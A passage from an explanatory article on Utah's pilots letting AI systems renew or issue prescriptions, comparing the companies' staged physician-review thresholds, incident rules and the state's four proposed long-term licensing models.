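The Utah Legislature now allows two extensions, but the contract mentions only one, so Doctronic and the state would presumably have to amend it to use the second. With both, the pilot could last until October 2028.

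On 9 October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still counted Doctronic among Utah's four AI prescribing pilots. It is unclear whether the state extended the pilot or let it end, because the Office's FAQ does not give the outcome.

After the term ends, Doctronic might still be able to use the AI to prepare requests, as long as its physicians approved every renewal and followed the ordinary telehealth rules. Without an extension, though, the company could not legally move on to Phase Two.

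### Outside evaluators and advisers

The State of Utah told the medical board in its slides that an independent evaluation of Doctronic had begun. The Office does not name the evaluator, describe the study's design or report any findings in the slides or the FAQ.

The Office gives more detail about its newer pilots, in which an AI can start treatment. Technical auditing firms and academic health organizations will review records of the AI's decisions, with patients' identities removed, and try to break its safeguards. Such a review can show whether the software followed its rules, but the reviewers would not learn that the man in Vernal had an alarming kidney test unless they also had his laboratory results.

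University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, the state's two big health systems, could fill that gap. The Office signed contracts with both to test AI tools and report back, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Both hold their own patients' charts, so they could compare an AI's decisions with the full record.

The medical board's AI working group now also meets regularly with the Office to discuss proposals and safeguards and to put regulators in touch with specialists. The Office does not say the group has a veto.

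A separate healthcare AI advisory group includes clinicians, researchers and policy experts. The state's partial list has 12 members, including five people with medical degrees, a pharmacist and a physician assistant. Their involvement partly answers the complaint that the five-member body overseeing the program has no doctors, although the advisory group doesn't run it.

Three of the 12 work for the University of Utah or Intermountain. If those institutions help the state choose pilots and then test the products, someone else should check their conclusions too.

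In the slides, the Office asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals and assess how the current pilots were performing.

### Stricter tests for later pilots

Legion Health's renewal pilot closely follows Doctronic's design but adds minimum rates of agreement between physicians and the AI. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a physician must check the first 250 requests before they are renewed, and the AI's decisions must match the physician's more than 98% of the time. Physicians then review the next 1,000 after renewal, where agreement must exceed 99%, before moving to a random monthly sample. The AI may renew only psychiatric maintenance drugs, such as common antidepressants, and may not renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines.

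The table compares Legion's stages with Doctronic's and with those of Nolla Health, whose AI can write a patient's first prescription for acne. The Nolla figures come from ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

| Company | Reviewed before sending | Reviewed afterwards | Final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 prescriptions in each medication group | 1,000 patients | 5–10% sample each month |
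| Legion Health | 250 requests, with over 98% agreement | 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement | Random sample each month |
| Nolla Health | 100 patients | 500 patients, with reviews every day | Sample each week |

Doctronic's early results would have failed Legion's first test, which requires an agreement rate above 98%, or at most 4 disagreements in 250 requests. At Doctronic's 91%, physicians would question about 23 of every 250 renewals the AI recommended. The more generous 97% figure would also fall short. The two companies renew different drugs, so this doesn't show that Legion's AI is better.

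Chance also affects whether a system passes Legion's first test. A system that physicians would agree with 97% of the time in the long run would still pass about one time in eight. At a long-run rate of 98.5%, a system would fail about one time in three.

A high pass mark can also put pressure on reviewers. If physicians agree with each other only about nine times in ten, as Doctronic's results suggest, an AI could hardly reach 98% on similar cases unless its reviewers were unusually lenient or influenced by its answer. Legion's narrower list may make agreement easier.

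Nolla's AI may treat only adults and may not prescribe tablets. It chooses from preapproved treatments using photographs of the patient's face and structured clinical data. The company reports that, before the pilot, clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. The pilot is scheduled to run until 5 October 2027.

Accounts of Nolla's review stages conflict. ASCO AI in Oncology says one physician approves each prescription in the first stage, while the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says pilots of this kind require two independent physicians. Before a pilot moves to the second stage, the Office wants at least 95% agreement and no case in which the AI ignored a rule requiring it to stop. Reviews then follow a weekly schedule in the second stage, and the third has a monthly audit of at least 10%, according to the Office.

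If the Office enforces the two-physician rule, Nolla will face a stricter check than Doctronic did. By the earlier estimate, two physicians would both have accepted only about 85% of Doctronic's recommendations. The stricter check makes sense because Nolla's AI has to diagnose the patient as well as judge whether a treatment is safe. But acne creams are less dangerous than many of the drugs on Doctronic's formulary, so a physician's early check could prevent more serious harm in Doctronic's pilot.

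The newer pilots also require the company to act after a critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event. It must tell the state within 24 hours, stop the AI from acting alone and have physicians check every case again. Doctronic's contract doesn't automatically require a return to full review, although the Office could impose one. The Office says patients in any active pilot, including Doctronic's, can request a free telehealth consultation with a physician at any hour.

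August AI will also offer renewals but had not begun by 8 October. The Office's general description of its renewal pilots applies to August AI, so a physician must approve each renewal before the company can advance.

Doctronic's experience seems to have influenced the design of these pilots more than it has shown that they are safe. Utah approved them before publishing any results from an AI that sent renewals by itself.

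### Have other states followed Utah?

No other state appears to have authorized an AI to renew prescriptions in this way. In its January announcement, the Utah Department of Commerce called the pilot the first state-approved program of its kind and said that Arizona and Texas had AI sandboxes and Wyoming was preparing one. A sandbox lets a state approve a similar pilot if a company applies and regulators agree to relax the licensing rules.

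Good results in Utah would not guarantee good results in those states. A state where doctors' offices and pharmacies share more records could give the AI better information, while a state with fewer safeguards could copy the renewal service without the physician review.

### What could replace the sandbox

After a pilot's three years end, the ordinary rules apply in full, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*. Even an AI that had passed every phase would then have to stop authorizing renewals unless the state changed the rules. The Office must report its findings and any laws it recommends to a legislative committee before 30 November each year.

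In its slides, Utah asked the medical board to help evaluate four long-term models. In the first, collaborative practice, an AI would work under a physician's oversight. This resembles the protocols that already let nurses and pharmacists handle renewals, so it would probably require the smallest change to the law. Its weakness is that "oversight" could mean anything from reading each request to signing a protocol once a year.

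The second model is the closest to Bressman's proposal to license AI much as states license doctors. The Food and Drug Administration would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor the AI through a "digital residency", and the licensing division would discipline it afterwards. Doctors in a residency treat patients under supervision that loosens as they gain experience, and Doctronic's three phases loosen supervision in roughly the same way. But new doctors have to pass national exams before starting a residency, whereas no federal agency tested Doctronic's AI before patients used it.

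The third model is a clinical trial framework, in which structured, monitored trials would supply the evidence. It would best address the current pilot's lack of a comparison group. But trials end, so the state would still need rules for an AI that did well in one.

The fourth, which the state calls AI lifecycle management, involves continued monitoring for harm, bias and "model drift", a decline in performance as conditions change. Unlike ordinary medical licensing, it accounts for the possibility that a company will replace much of its software overnight. After each major update, the state could require the company to repeat some tests and could bring back advance review until the software passed.

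The models could be combined. For instance, Utah might require a trial before granting a license and continued monitoring to keep it. How much independence the license should allow is both a technical and a political question. Kirk Cullimore, the state senator who sponsored the law behind the sandbox, said in the Utah Department of Commerce announcement that the pilot reinforced the principle of "doctor, not device", with automation supporting human judgment rather than replacing it. That describes Phase One well, but it is hard to reconcile with Phase Three, in which physicians would never see most renewals.

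Discipline would also work differently for software. When the licensing division suspends a doctor, that doctor's patients have to find someone else. If it suspended an AI that served the whole state, everyone who relied on the AI would need another way to renew prescriptions at the same time, including people who used it because they had no doctor.
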